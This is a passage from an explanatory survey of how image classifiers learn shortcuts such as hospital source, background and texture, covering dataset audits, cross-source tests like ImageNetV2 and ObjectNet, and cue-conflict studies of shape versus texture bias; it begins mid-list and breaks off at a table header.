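2. For each attribute A and label Y, the auditor computes the utility as the mutual information MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A), where H is the uncertainty in bits. In the table of hospitals, the uncertainty about pneumonia is 1 bit at first and 0.47 bits for someone who knows the hospital, so the utility is 0.53.
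3. The auditor splits the dataset into several parts, trains a network on all but one of them to predict A from the image, and applies it to the remaining part. Repeating this for each part yields a prediction Â for every image, always from a network that did not train on that image.
4. The detectability is the mutual information MI(A; Â) between the attribute and its prediction.
5. The auditor plots the attributes by utility and detectability. Those that score high on both are the candidates for shortcuts.

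Drenkow's team also adjusts both scores for chance and for the number of categories, which avoids the scanner problem above.

Step 3 can make an attribute seem detectable in the images when it is not. A network that recognises pneumonia could answer "hospital A" for every patient who has it and be right 90% of the time, even if the images bore no trace of the hospital. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with an imaginary artifact in *Data AUDIT*, the forerunner of G-AUDIT. They left a set of skin images unchanged and marked some at random as having the artifact, choosing malignant lesions more often. When the association was strong enough, networks predicted the artifact well above chance. After the researchers controlled for the diagnosis, the predictions contained no information about the artifact. G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate network within each diagnosis, where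 recognising the disease cannot help. It does not separate the examples this way when the label depends on the data instead of causing them, because doing so could then create a false association.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the procedure to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
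| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The highest-ranking attributes, including the original height and width of the image, have nothing to do with the patient. Drenkow and colleagues resized all the images to 224 × 224 pixels before training, so the networks must have inferred the original dimensions from other traces. They suggest that these attributes are proxies for the type of camera or the clinic. Skin colour is easier to detect than age, but it carries no information about the label in this dataset, so using it would not improve a classifier's accuracy.

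A utility of 0.05 is small, about that of a yes-or-no attribute that matches a balanced label in 63% of images. To measure how utility affects performance, the researchers inserted an artificial mark that was always detectable, varied how often it matched the label, and tested the trained classifiers with the relationship reversed. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one (0.5 is chance). When the mark had the same utility as year and image size, AUC dropped by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect and their relationship to the label seldom reverses completely.

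Dermatologists place rulers beside lesions to measure them, and earlier researchers had found networks using the rulers as a cue for melanoma. ISIC 2019's recorded attributes do not include rulers, but Pavlak and colleagues included them when they audited HAM10000, another set of skin images, from two sites. They ranked the source of the data as the greatest concern, followed by skin type, rulers and ink markings. They left out age, sex and place on the body because these matter clinically. A team that removed only the rulers would therefore leave in place the data source, which is a stronger candidate for a shortcut.

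Pavlak and colleagues also tested whether such scores predict harm by planting artifacts in 36 combinations of type and strength of association. Classifiers lost more AUC when the artifact had a higher utility and, at equal utility, when it was more detectable. The method missed four combinations, all with very mild image compression, but these had no measurable effect on the classifiers. These results support the ranking well, but only for planted artifacts.

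A high score for a natural attribute shows that a network can be trained to detect it, but the diagnostic classifier may not use the attribute, even if its features encode it. Drenkow and colleagues trained a new last layer on the frozen features of lesion classifiers, and it recovered the year of collection almost perfectly. The original last layer may still ignore that information, as some last layers ignored core features in Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments. G-AUDIT also gives core and spurious features the same kind of score, so someone who knows the subject has to decide whether a high-ranking attribute is a core feature.

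### Training without the object

The checks above can only test for factors that someone recorded. A more open-ended check is to remove the object from every image, train a classifier on what is left, and see whether it still predicts the label.

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, hid the lesions in stages. They first blacked out each lesion but kept its outline, which doctors use in diagnosis. They then covered the outline with a black box. Because the box still revealed the lesion's size, they enlarged the smaller boxes to 250 × 250 pixels in images of 299 × 299, about 70% of the area. Networks trained and tested on images without any lesion still scored above the 67% AUC that 157 German dermatologists achieved on intact images. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) likewise reports predictions far above chance with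 at least 70% of the image hidden. The comparison with doctors is unreliable because they judged a different set of images and had not trained on this dataset, so chance, an AUC of 50%, is the safer baseline.

The remaining signal can be invisible to people. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a 2015 study in which Model and Shamir classified small background patches from several object datasets. Accuracy was above chance for every dataset, although the patches contained nothing a person could interpret. According to *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025), the effect was much larger in datasets photographed under controlled conditions, such as COIL-100, than in those collected from the web. Controlled conditions evidently do not prevent the problem. For example, if a photographer finishes one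 object before starting the next, a small drift in the lighting will correlate with the label.

Chance accuracy also depends on the mix of classes. If 80% of the lesions are benign, a classifier that always answers "benign" is 80% accurate, so the auditor should use AUC or average the accuracy over the classes.

A score above chance with the object masked does not prove that a classifier trained on whole images uses a shortcut. The mask may reveal information about the object. In the last stage of Bissoto and colleagues' experiment, for example, the largest lesions still had larger boxes. The surroundings may also contain real evidence, such as sun-damaged skin. And a classifier that sees the whole image may ignore the background, even if a classifier that sees only the background can use it, just as Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the photograph when there was a digit above it.

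### From the audit to a list of tests

To turn the results into a list of tests, the auditor first asks a specialist to remove the core features. Attributes with a probable common cause then become one entry. In ISIC 2019, for instance, year, height and width may all reflect the camera. The auditor sorts the entries by utility and then by detectability, and moves up those whose relationship to the label is likely to change where people will use the classifier. For a skin-lesion classifier, the top of the list might look like this:

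| Cue | Reason for suspicion | Test of the trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic or camera | Highest-ranked attributes in both skin-lesion audits | Images from a clinic that supplied no training data |
| Ruler or ink marking | Detectable and associated with the label in HAM10000 | The same lesion with and without the ruler or marking |
| Skin around the lesion | Above-chance AUC with the lesion covered | The same lesion with different surroundings |

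The list of recorded attributes may also omit a cue. To check, the auditor can train a simple model to predict the label from those attributes alone and compare it with a network trained on images without the object. If the network does clearly better, the images probably contain an unrecorded cue, and the auditor has to look for it in the images that the network classifies most confidently.

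## Testing the classifier on images from another source

An audit of the dataset shows which cues a classifier could use. To find out how much the classifier depends on them, researchers can test it on images with the same labels from another source and compare its accuracy with that on held-out images from the original source. Torralba and Efros tested their car classifiers on other datasets this way. A new source changes many cues at once, so researchers don't have to guess the cue in advance, but they also can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone which change caused it.

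The best-known results date from 2018 to 2021, so they no longer indicate how well current models do. But the researchers investigated the drops in performance closely enough to show how such a test can mislead.

### Camera traps at new locations

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when it senses heat or motion. The background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer chooses the view. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 camera-trap images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animals. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken at those locations on other days and on images from nine new locations.

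| Input | Error at known locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

New species or changed class frequencies probably do not explain the drop, because all the locations were in one region with the same species and the overall mix of classes was similar in the two test sets. But each location had its own mix of animals, so the background helped to predict the species during training. Cropping out most of the background nearly halved the gap between known and new locations, from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points, although the error was more than twice as high at new locations with or without cropping. The smaller gap fits a background shortcut but does not prove one, because cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input and lowered the error at the known locations too.

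Adding more training images from the same locations hardly improved accuracy at new ones. The classifier correctly identified 80.6% of cropped animals at new locations when trained on a quarter of the images from each training location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which draw a box around the animal. When the detectors could use the most confident frame of each short sequence, they found animals almost as well at new locations as at known ones. When the classifier could do the same, its error in naming cropped animals still rose from 7.06% at known locations to 15.77% at new ones.

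The dataset remains in use. *WildIng* (2026) combines it with pictures from the African savanna to test how well wildlife models transfer between regions.

### Pneumonia at an unseen hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from two American institutions and kept X-rays from a third for testing.

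| Source | X-rays | With pneumonia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. Images from the same hospital tie, and a tie counts as half a success in the AUC. The AUC of this rule is then the average of two proportions:

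pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai: 14,515/15,868 = 0.915

other images that come from NIH: 110,767/138,648 = 0.799

AUC = (0.915 + 0.799)/2 = 0.857

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test images. A network could easily follow it, because one they trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified it in more than 99.9% of the images from these two institutions.

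The classifier trained on images from both institutions reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two combined, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. Classifiers trained on a single institution's images scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH when tested on images from the same institution. Combining the data therefore raised the overall score without clearly improving diagnosis at either institution.

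The reason lies in the pairs of images that the AUC compares. In 73.1% of them, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. Both come from Mount Sinai in 18.4% of pairs and both from NIH in 6.8%, and in the remaining 1.7% the pneumonia case comes from NIH and the other image from Mount Sinai. Suppose that a classifier ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and used the lungs only to rank images within each hospital. Its AUC would be

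0.731 × 1 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 + 0.017 × 0 = 0.929

which is almost exactly the observed 0.931.

On the Indiana images, the AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815, which is still slightly better than the classifier's results within either training hospital. It is also higher than the Indiana results of the two single-hospital classifiers, 0.725 and 0.756, although 39 cases of pneumonia are too few for a precise comparison. The drop therefore shows that 0.931 was inflated, not that the classifier was worse at diagnosis in Indiana.

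Better evidence of harm comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues controlled the association between institution and pneumonia. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the institutions changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two institutions | AUC, Indiana |
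|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The Indiana images and labels were the same in every row, so they cannot explain the differences in the Indiana results. A stronger link between hospital and diagnosis raised the internal score and lowered the external one, as expected if the classifier was relying on a shortcut.

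Images from one hospital can come from several sources. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency images without error. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images had inverted colours.

Early COVID-19 datasets often had an even stronger association between source and diagnosis, because all the positive images came from one set of sources and all the negative ones from another. The covid-xray-5k dataset, for example, combined 184 COVID-19 images from websites and publications with 5,000 older X-rays from a single hospital. A rule that only recognises the source would have an AUC of 1 on such a dataset. Joseph Janizek called this "worst-case confounding" in an account by the University of Washington's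 Allen School (2021), and explained that it lets a system recognise datasets without learning anything about the disease.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays did very well on held-out images from the training sources and much worse on images from elsewhere. The detectors relied partly on the position of the shoulders and on the markers that distinguish left from right. Pretraining on other chest X-rays can reduce such a drop.

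### ImageNetV2 and the dispute over harder images

Accuracy can fall even when researchers try to keep the source the same. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process that produced ImageNet's test images. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and paid online workers to select the pictures that showed the right object, using instructions close to the original ones. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the old test set. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

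ImageNetV2 should leave most shortcuts intact, since Flickr users presumably still photograph cows on grass. Models might instead score lower on it because they had adapted to the original test set, which researchers had used to choose models and settings for almost ten years. The new images might also be harder.

Let S be the old test set and D the distribution it came from, and let S′ and D′ be their new counterparts. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

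acc(S) − acc(S′) = [acc(S) − acc(D)] + [acc(D) − acc(D′)] + [acc(D′) − acc(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of adaptation, the second is the difference between the two distributions, and the third is chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one percentage point either way. Nobody can measure acc(D) directly, so a single model's scores cannot separate the first two brackets.

Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models. If researchers had been adapting their models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, new accuracy rose along a nearly straight line:

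new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A model that was 10 points better on the old test set was about 11 points better on the new one. This is evidence against growing adaptation, but Recht and colleagues concede that adaptation might cause roughly the same drop in accuracy for every model, which would leave the slope unchanged.

The researchers found direct evidence that the choice of images matters. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. The researchers assembled three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed any mislabelled images by hand.

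| Test set | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy from the old test set |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old images (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest available | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Easier images could therefore remove the drop entirely. But the old test images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so ImageNetV2 seemed no harder than the old set, and the models still lost almost 12 points on it.

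Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this discrepancy to the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. Suppose every image is either clear, and 90% of people would select it, or ambiguous, and 60% would. Suppose also that 90% of the old test images are clear, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered them, but only 40% of the new candidates are. By Bayes' rule, an image that 8 of 10 workers selected is then 94% likely to be clear if it comes from the old test set, but only 52% likely if it comes from the new candidates. Both images have a measured frequency of 0.8, but the expected true frequency is 0.88 for the old one and 0.75 for the new one.

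To check this, Engstrom and colleagues showed old and new images to 40 workers each, mixed together so that the workers could not tell which set an image came from. The old images now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. The original data also supported this, since matching with five workers' judgments per image, which are noisier than ten, widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points.

After correcting for the noise, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an average drop of 11.7 remained unexplained. Harder images therefore account for about two thirds of the drop, as Recht and colleagues had suspected. But the correction weakens Recht and colleagues' argument against adaptation, because the slope becomes 1.01 ± 0.09. The slope may now be slightly below 1, so small losses from adaptation can no longer be ruled out. Adaptation could explain some of the remaining 3.6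 points, but so could other differences in how the two sets of images were collected. For example, the old images had passed two rounds of human judgment by the end of the experiment, and the new ones only one.

### ObjectNet

ImageNetV2 imitates ImageNet, but Barbu, Mayo and colleagues designed the test set in *ObjectNet* (2019) to differ from it. Online workers used a mobile app to photograph everyday objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. According to the paper's abstract, recognition models trained on other datasets performed 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on other benchmarks.

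ObjectNet has no matching training set. TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) quotes the researchers' explanation that collecting training and test sets separately may avoid correlations that large models can exploit but people cannot detect. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that the licence also forbids tuning models on ObjectNet.

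The drop is much larger than the one on ImageNetV2, so repeating the collection process cannot by itself explain it. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, pointed out that besides having random backgrounds, ObjectNet scenes often contain several objects, whereas ImageNet pictures usually show one. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in the 18,574 images of the shared classes and ran six models on the boxes alone. Accuracy rose by around 20–30% compared with the same models on whole images. One model's accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

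The boxes removed misleading backgrounds and also indicated which object to name, and either change could explain the improvement. Borji estimated that a gap of at least 15% to ImageNet would remain even after the most generous correction. He found wrong labels and objects that people can hardly recognise, such as the tennis racket in one picture, so some of this gap is not due to the models. In a pilot study for ObjectNet, human accuracy was about 95%, but participants named the objects present in a scene, which is a different task from choosing one label.

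ObjectNet also cannot show how much of the drop comes from viewpoint, because it changes the background at the same time. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) isolates the effect of viewpoint by showing computer models of objects without a background, once in their usual position and once rotated, so only the rotation can cause a difference in accuracy. Half of the images were ones that a neural network had already misclassified, which would make networks look weaker than they are, so the study also compares people and networks on the other half alone.

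*Objaverse* (2022) uses a less strict comparison. It shows each object from 12 random directions and compares a model's average accuracy across all views with the share of objects it classifies correctly from at least one view. The second figure was much higher, which the study attributes to familiar views, but repeated attempts also raise it. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each view, regardless of direction, would classify 72% of objects correctly at least once.

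### Finding the cause of a drop

Each possible cause of a drop calls for a different check:

| Possible cause | Extra check | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Weaken the link between cue and label in the training data and test again on the same new images | Accuracy on the new images rises |
| Harder images | Train a second model on images from the new source | It also does badly on held-out images from that source |
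| Different labelling rules | Have one group of annotators relabel a mixed sample from both sources | The drop shrinks with the new labels |
| Changed class frequencies | Measure accuracy for each class and average with the old frequencies | The drop disappears |
| View never seen in training | Show the same objects in familiar and unfamiliar views with the background held fixed | Accuracy falls only for the unfamiliar views |
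| Adaptation to the old test set | Test on unused images from the original collection | The drop appears there too |

Zech and colleagues' results show why it is useful to compare a classifier from elsewhere with one trained on the new source. The Mount Sinai classifier's AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.717 on NIH images, a drop of 0.085, but it was only 0.033 below the classifier trained at NIH, which reached 0.750. The NIH classifier's AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 on Mount Sinai images, a drop of 0.055, but it was 0.107 below the classifier trained at Mount Sinai. The drop alone therefore overstated the loss from transfer in the first case and understated it in the second. The comparison is still imperfect, because a model trained on the new source may have learned that source's own shortcuts.

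Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, and models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new version. In a small experiment, human accuracy was not significantly different on the images that had become hardest for the models. Those images were apparently harder only for the models, so their difficulty does not excuse the models' failure.

Class frequencies matter most when a test measures the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct. Zech and colleagues set their combined classifier to detect about 95% of pneumonia cases. On images from the two training institutions, 28% of its positive predictions were correct, compared with 1.3% in Indiana. Indiana's lower share of pneumonia would have reduced the figure to about 3% even if the classifier had kept the same error rates within each class, so most of the drop is not due to what the classifier learned.

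Labelling rules can differ even when the class has the same name. Software labelled Mount Sinai's images, counting pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility. In Indiana, human curators read the reports. Some of the difference between 34.2% and 1.0% therefore probably comes from different definitions of "pneumonia", and a classifier trained under one rule will appear to make mistakes when tested under the other.

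When it isn't practical to redraw the training data, as the first check requires, researchers can instead train the model to ignore a suspected cue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) does this for view position, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. The resulting classifier did better at outside hospitals than a standard one, which suggests that relying on view position had made the standard classifier less accurate there.

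A classifier can also keep its accuracy at a new hospital while depending on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues warn that external data alone cannot establish that a system relies on signs of the disease, because its shortcuts may also work elsewhere. Zech and colleagues describe a likely case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is often easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. A classifier that relies on the drain could do well at every hospital that treats the condition this way but miss untreated patients. Testing it on another hospital's images would not expose the problem unless someone scored the patients without drains separately.

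## Testing whether the model uses texture or shape

Researchers can test which cue a classifier follows by making images in which two cues indicate different classes. In the best-known test of this kind, the cues are an object's shape and its texture, the fine pattern of its surface, such as fur or wrinkled skin.

An elephant's skin texture is part of the animal, unlike the grass behind a cow. Relying on texture is a shortcut only if the classifier must also recognise elephants whose skin looks different or is hard to see, as in drawings, fog or blurred pictures.

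### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer, which gives one picture the surface pattern of another. The method starts from a trained network's responses to both pictures. Let F_ik be the response of filter i at position k. For the skin, a program computes

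G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk

which is large when filters i and j respond strongly in the same places. The sum runs over all positions, so G records which small patterns occur together but not where they are. In simplified form, the program then adjusts the pixels of a new image to reduce

a · ‖F(new) − F(cat)‖² + b · ‖G(new) − G(skin)‖²

where a and b set the balance. The first term keeps the cat's contours in place, and the second covers the picture with elephant skin. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% on the result, and no kind of cat was among its three most probable classes.

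The researchers first tried black silhouettes and edge drawings, on which networks did much worse than people. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed because the images looked unfamiliar. The researchers designed the cue-conflict images to look more natural, combining 160 pictures of objects with 48 textures from the same 16 categories. All four networks in the study classified every original object and texture image correctly, so they could recognise each cue by itself.

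The human data include 48,560 trials with 97 people in nine experiments. In the main cue-conflict experiment, ten people each classified 1,280 images. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds. A noise pattern followed, to limit the brain's feedback processing, which these networks lack. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

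Geirhos and colleagues summarised the answers as

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Ten other people, whom the researchers told to ignore the shapes and name the textures, still gave many shape answers.

### What shape bias leaves out

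The formula ignores every image on which the answer matches neither cue. Suppose that three networks classify the same 1,000 cue-conflict images:

| Network | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 600 | 200 | 25% |
| B | 200 | 50 | 750 | 80% |
| C | 600 | 200 | 200 | 75% |

Model B could be model A after a change in training. Its shape bias is more than three times as high, but only because it no longer recognises most of the textures that A did. It recognises no more shapes than A. Model C recognises three times as many shapes as B but has a lower shape bias. A shape bias is therefore hard to interpret without the share of all images on which the model named the shape.

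Geirhos and colleagues plot the share of answers that matched either the texture or the shape, and note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

To test whether ImageNet had caused the texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet. They gave each ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, using a different style-transfer method from the one used to make the test images. The new texture is unrelated to the label, while the larger shapes mostly remain.

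They trained a ResNet-50 on these images and compared it with BagNet-9, a variant whose features each cover at most 9 × 9 pixels. The table gives top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring classes.

| Training images → test images | ResNet-50 | BagNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → ImageNet | 92.9% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet → Stylized | 16.4% | 1.4% |
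| Stylized → Stylized | 79.0% | 10.0% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 82.6% | 10.9% |

BagNet-9 reached 70% on ImageNet without relating distant parts of the picture to each other, so tiny patches contain enough information to classify much of the benchmark. It performed very poorly on Stylized-ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet learned features that transferred well to ordinary photographs, and its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% after training on ImageNet. The same architecture can therefore favour texture or shape, depending on its training images.

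Geirhos and colleagues also credited shape-based features with making networks more robust. In their own tests, the network trained on stylised images withstood most distortions better than the standard one. The evidence is less clear on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage. The standard ResNet-50 scored 76.7 (a measure of error, so lower is better). Training on both standard and stylised images reduced this to 69.3, but the network trained only on stylised images scored 77.3 despite its strong shape bias. Shape bias alone therefore cannot explain the improvement, some of which may come from the greater variety of training images.

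Less drastic changes to training also affect the bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adding colour distortion, noise and blur to the training images substantially reduced texture bias, while random cropping increased it. Cropping probably has this effect because it often cuts off part of an object's outline but leaves the texture intact.

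### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a conflict between cues shows which one dominates, but not how much a model needs either. They also criticise the images and the human experiment:

- The supposed texture includes colour and pieces of contour. For man-made objects, for instance, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many copies side by side, so the "bottle texture" contains bottles.
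- The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives it a larger area than the shape.
- The icons that participants clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged people to answer by shape.

The second objection has some support in the original study. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white in a control experiment, the networks showed a weaker texture bias. The third objection affects only the human score.

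Another flaw works in the opposite direction. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* that the cat with elephant skin keeps traces of its own eyes and face. A network could therefore name the cat without using its overall shape.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained:

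relative accuracy = accuracy with the cue weakened / accuracy on the original images

They chose 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. They cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people classified the same images by choosing from a list of category names instead of icons.

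| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was reduced and almost three quarters when local shape was disrupted. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88% depended more on local shape than on texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training makes them much less sensitive to losing it.

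However, the shuffle removed more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture. By the researchers' measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape, while a filter with almost the same settings as this one left about 52% of the texture. Some of the difference between the two columns must come from this imbalance. Comparing people with networks in the same column avoids the problem.

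Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges from an 8 × 8 shuffle over the unshuffled image. On a scale where 1 means no loss, the ResNet-50 with basic training scored 0.540 with these lines and 0.069 after shuffling. So the lines alone caused about half of its drop, although they also interrupt some real contours. ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.911 with the lines and 0.347 after shuffling, so artificial edges explain little of its drop.

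A further difficulty is that cues can be redundant. A small loss from suppressing a cue shows that a network can do without it, but the network may still follow that cue when others contradict it. Suppose a network can identify an elephant from its skin or its shape, and goes by the skin whenever the two disagree. Its shape bias would be zero, but reducing the texture of an ordinary photograph would not change its answer, because the shape is still enough to identify the elephant. The network would therefore seem not to rely on texture at all.

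The two sides also define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, which may contain small shapes, while Burgert and colleagues count the contours of parts as local shape. A region filled with many bottles may therefore be texture under the first definition and local shape under the second. Under either definition, the older networks depend heavily on local structure. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy when each image was cut into nine pieces and the pieces were shuffled, so it rarely needed their original arrangement.

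Neither cue is right for every task. In further experiments by Burgert and colleagues, networks for satellite images depended more on texture than those for everyday photographs, and networks for medical images depended more on colour. Fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline, so a shape-biased classifier would not be better at classifying them.

### Recognising the overall shape

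People kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, so even they don't need global shape to classify these photographs. To test whether a network can use global shape, researchers need images that can't be classified from their local parts alone.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, rearranged animal silhouettes into "Frankensteins" that kept the local features but not the overall configuration. This reduced human accuracy but not that of the networks. The networks' stable accuracy is a bad sign, because a network that used the configuration should have become less accurate when it changed. York University's *Study* (2022) quotes Elder's view that the shortcuts such networks take could be dangerous in practical use.

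In a larger comparison, published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, some images were plain silhouettes and others showed texture without an outline. Others were filled with many small copies of an object, which preserved its inner details but removed its large outline. No network matched the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever only the overall shape could identify the object.

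In a follow-up experiment, the team filled outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still recognised them easily, but most networks did not, and labelled cats and butterflies as "crossword puzzle", "window grille" and "chain mail". This is another cue conflict, and "chain mail" is a fair description of the surface. The plain silhouettes are better evidence that the networks have trouble with global shape, because they contain no competing pattern. But silhouettes are also unusual images for a network trained on photographs, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the errors.

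*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks can join separate pieces of a contour into an object. The study showed 50 people and 1,038 networks black-and-white pictures of objects from 12 categories, with the contours broken into short lines or dots. All the people and networks classified the original colour images perfectly, but some networks struggled even with complete contours. On the broken ones, human accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on how much of the contour was missing, while most networks scored only slightly above chance (8.3%). A network can therefore recognise colour photographs without being able to join contour fragments.

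This result seems to contradict a study in *PLOS Computational Biology*. According to the Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, the study found that even simple networks without feedback connections can join fragments into outlines. The two findings are compatible if such networks can learn to join contours but ordinary training on photographs does little to encourage this.

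Both outline and shading reveal an object's shape. To separate their effects, Cutler and colleagues rendered 100 computer models of objects from 12 directions and covered each picture with 100 textures from ten categories. One version kept the shading and the shadows that parts of an object cast on each other, and the other kept only the outline. People were much better than every network at classifying the objects by shape, but the gap was smaller when shading was present. Earlier tests that used only outlines may therefore have exaggerated the networks' texture bias.

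The human advantage in this study is hard to interpret because the experimenters told participants to name the shape and ignore the texture. The networks received no such instruction and gave one answer whether shape or texture was being tested. The study therefore compared how well people can name the shape when asked with which cue determined the networks' answers.

The comparison between viewpoints does not depend on this difference. Shading helped people mainly with unusual views, such as an elephant from behind, but it helped networks most with familiar views. Cutler and colleagues argue that people use shading to infer an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks use it only as another surface cue. If networks inferred the structure, shading should have helped them most with unusual views, where the outline is least informative.

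### Where the findings conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions:

| Question | Evidence | Typical result for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
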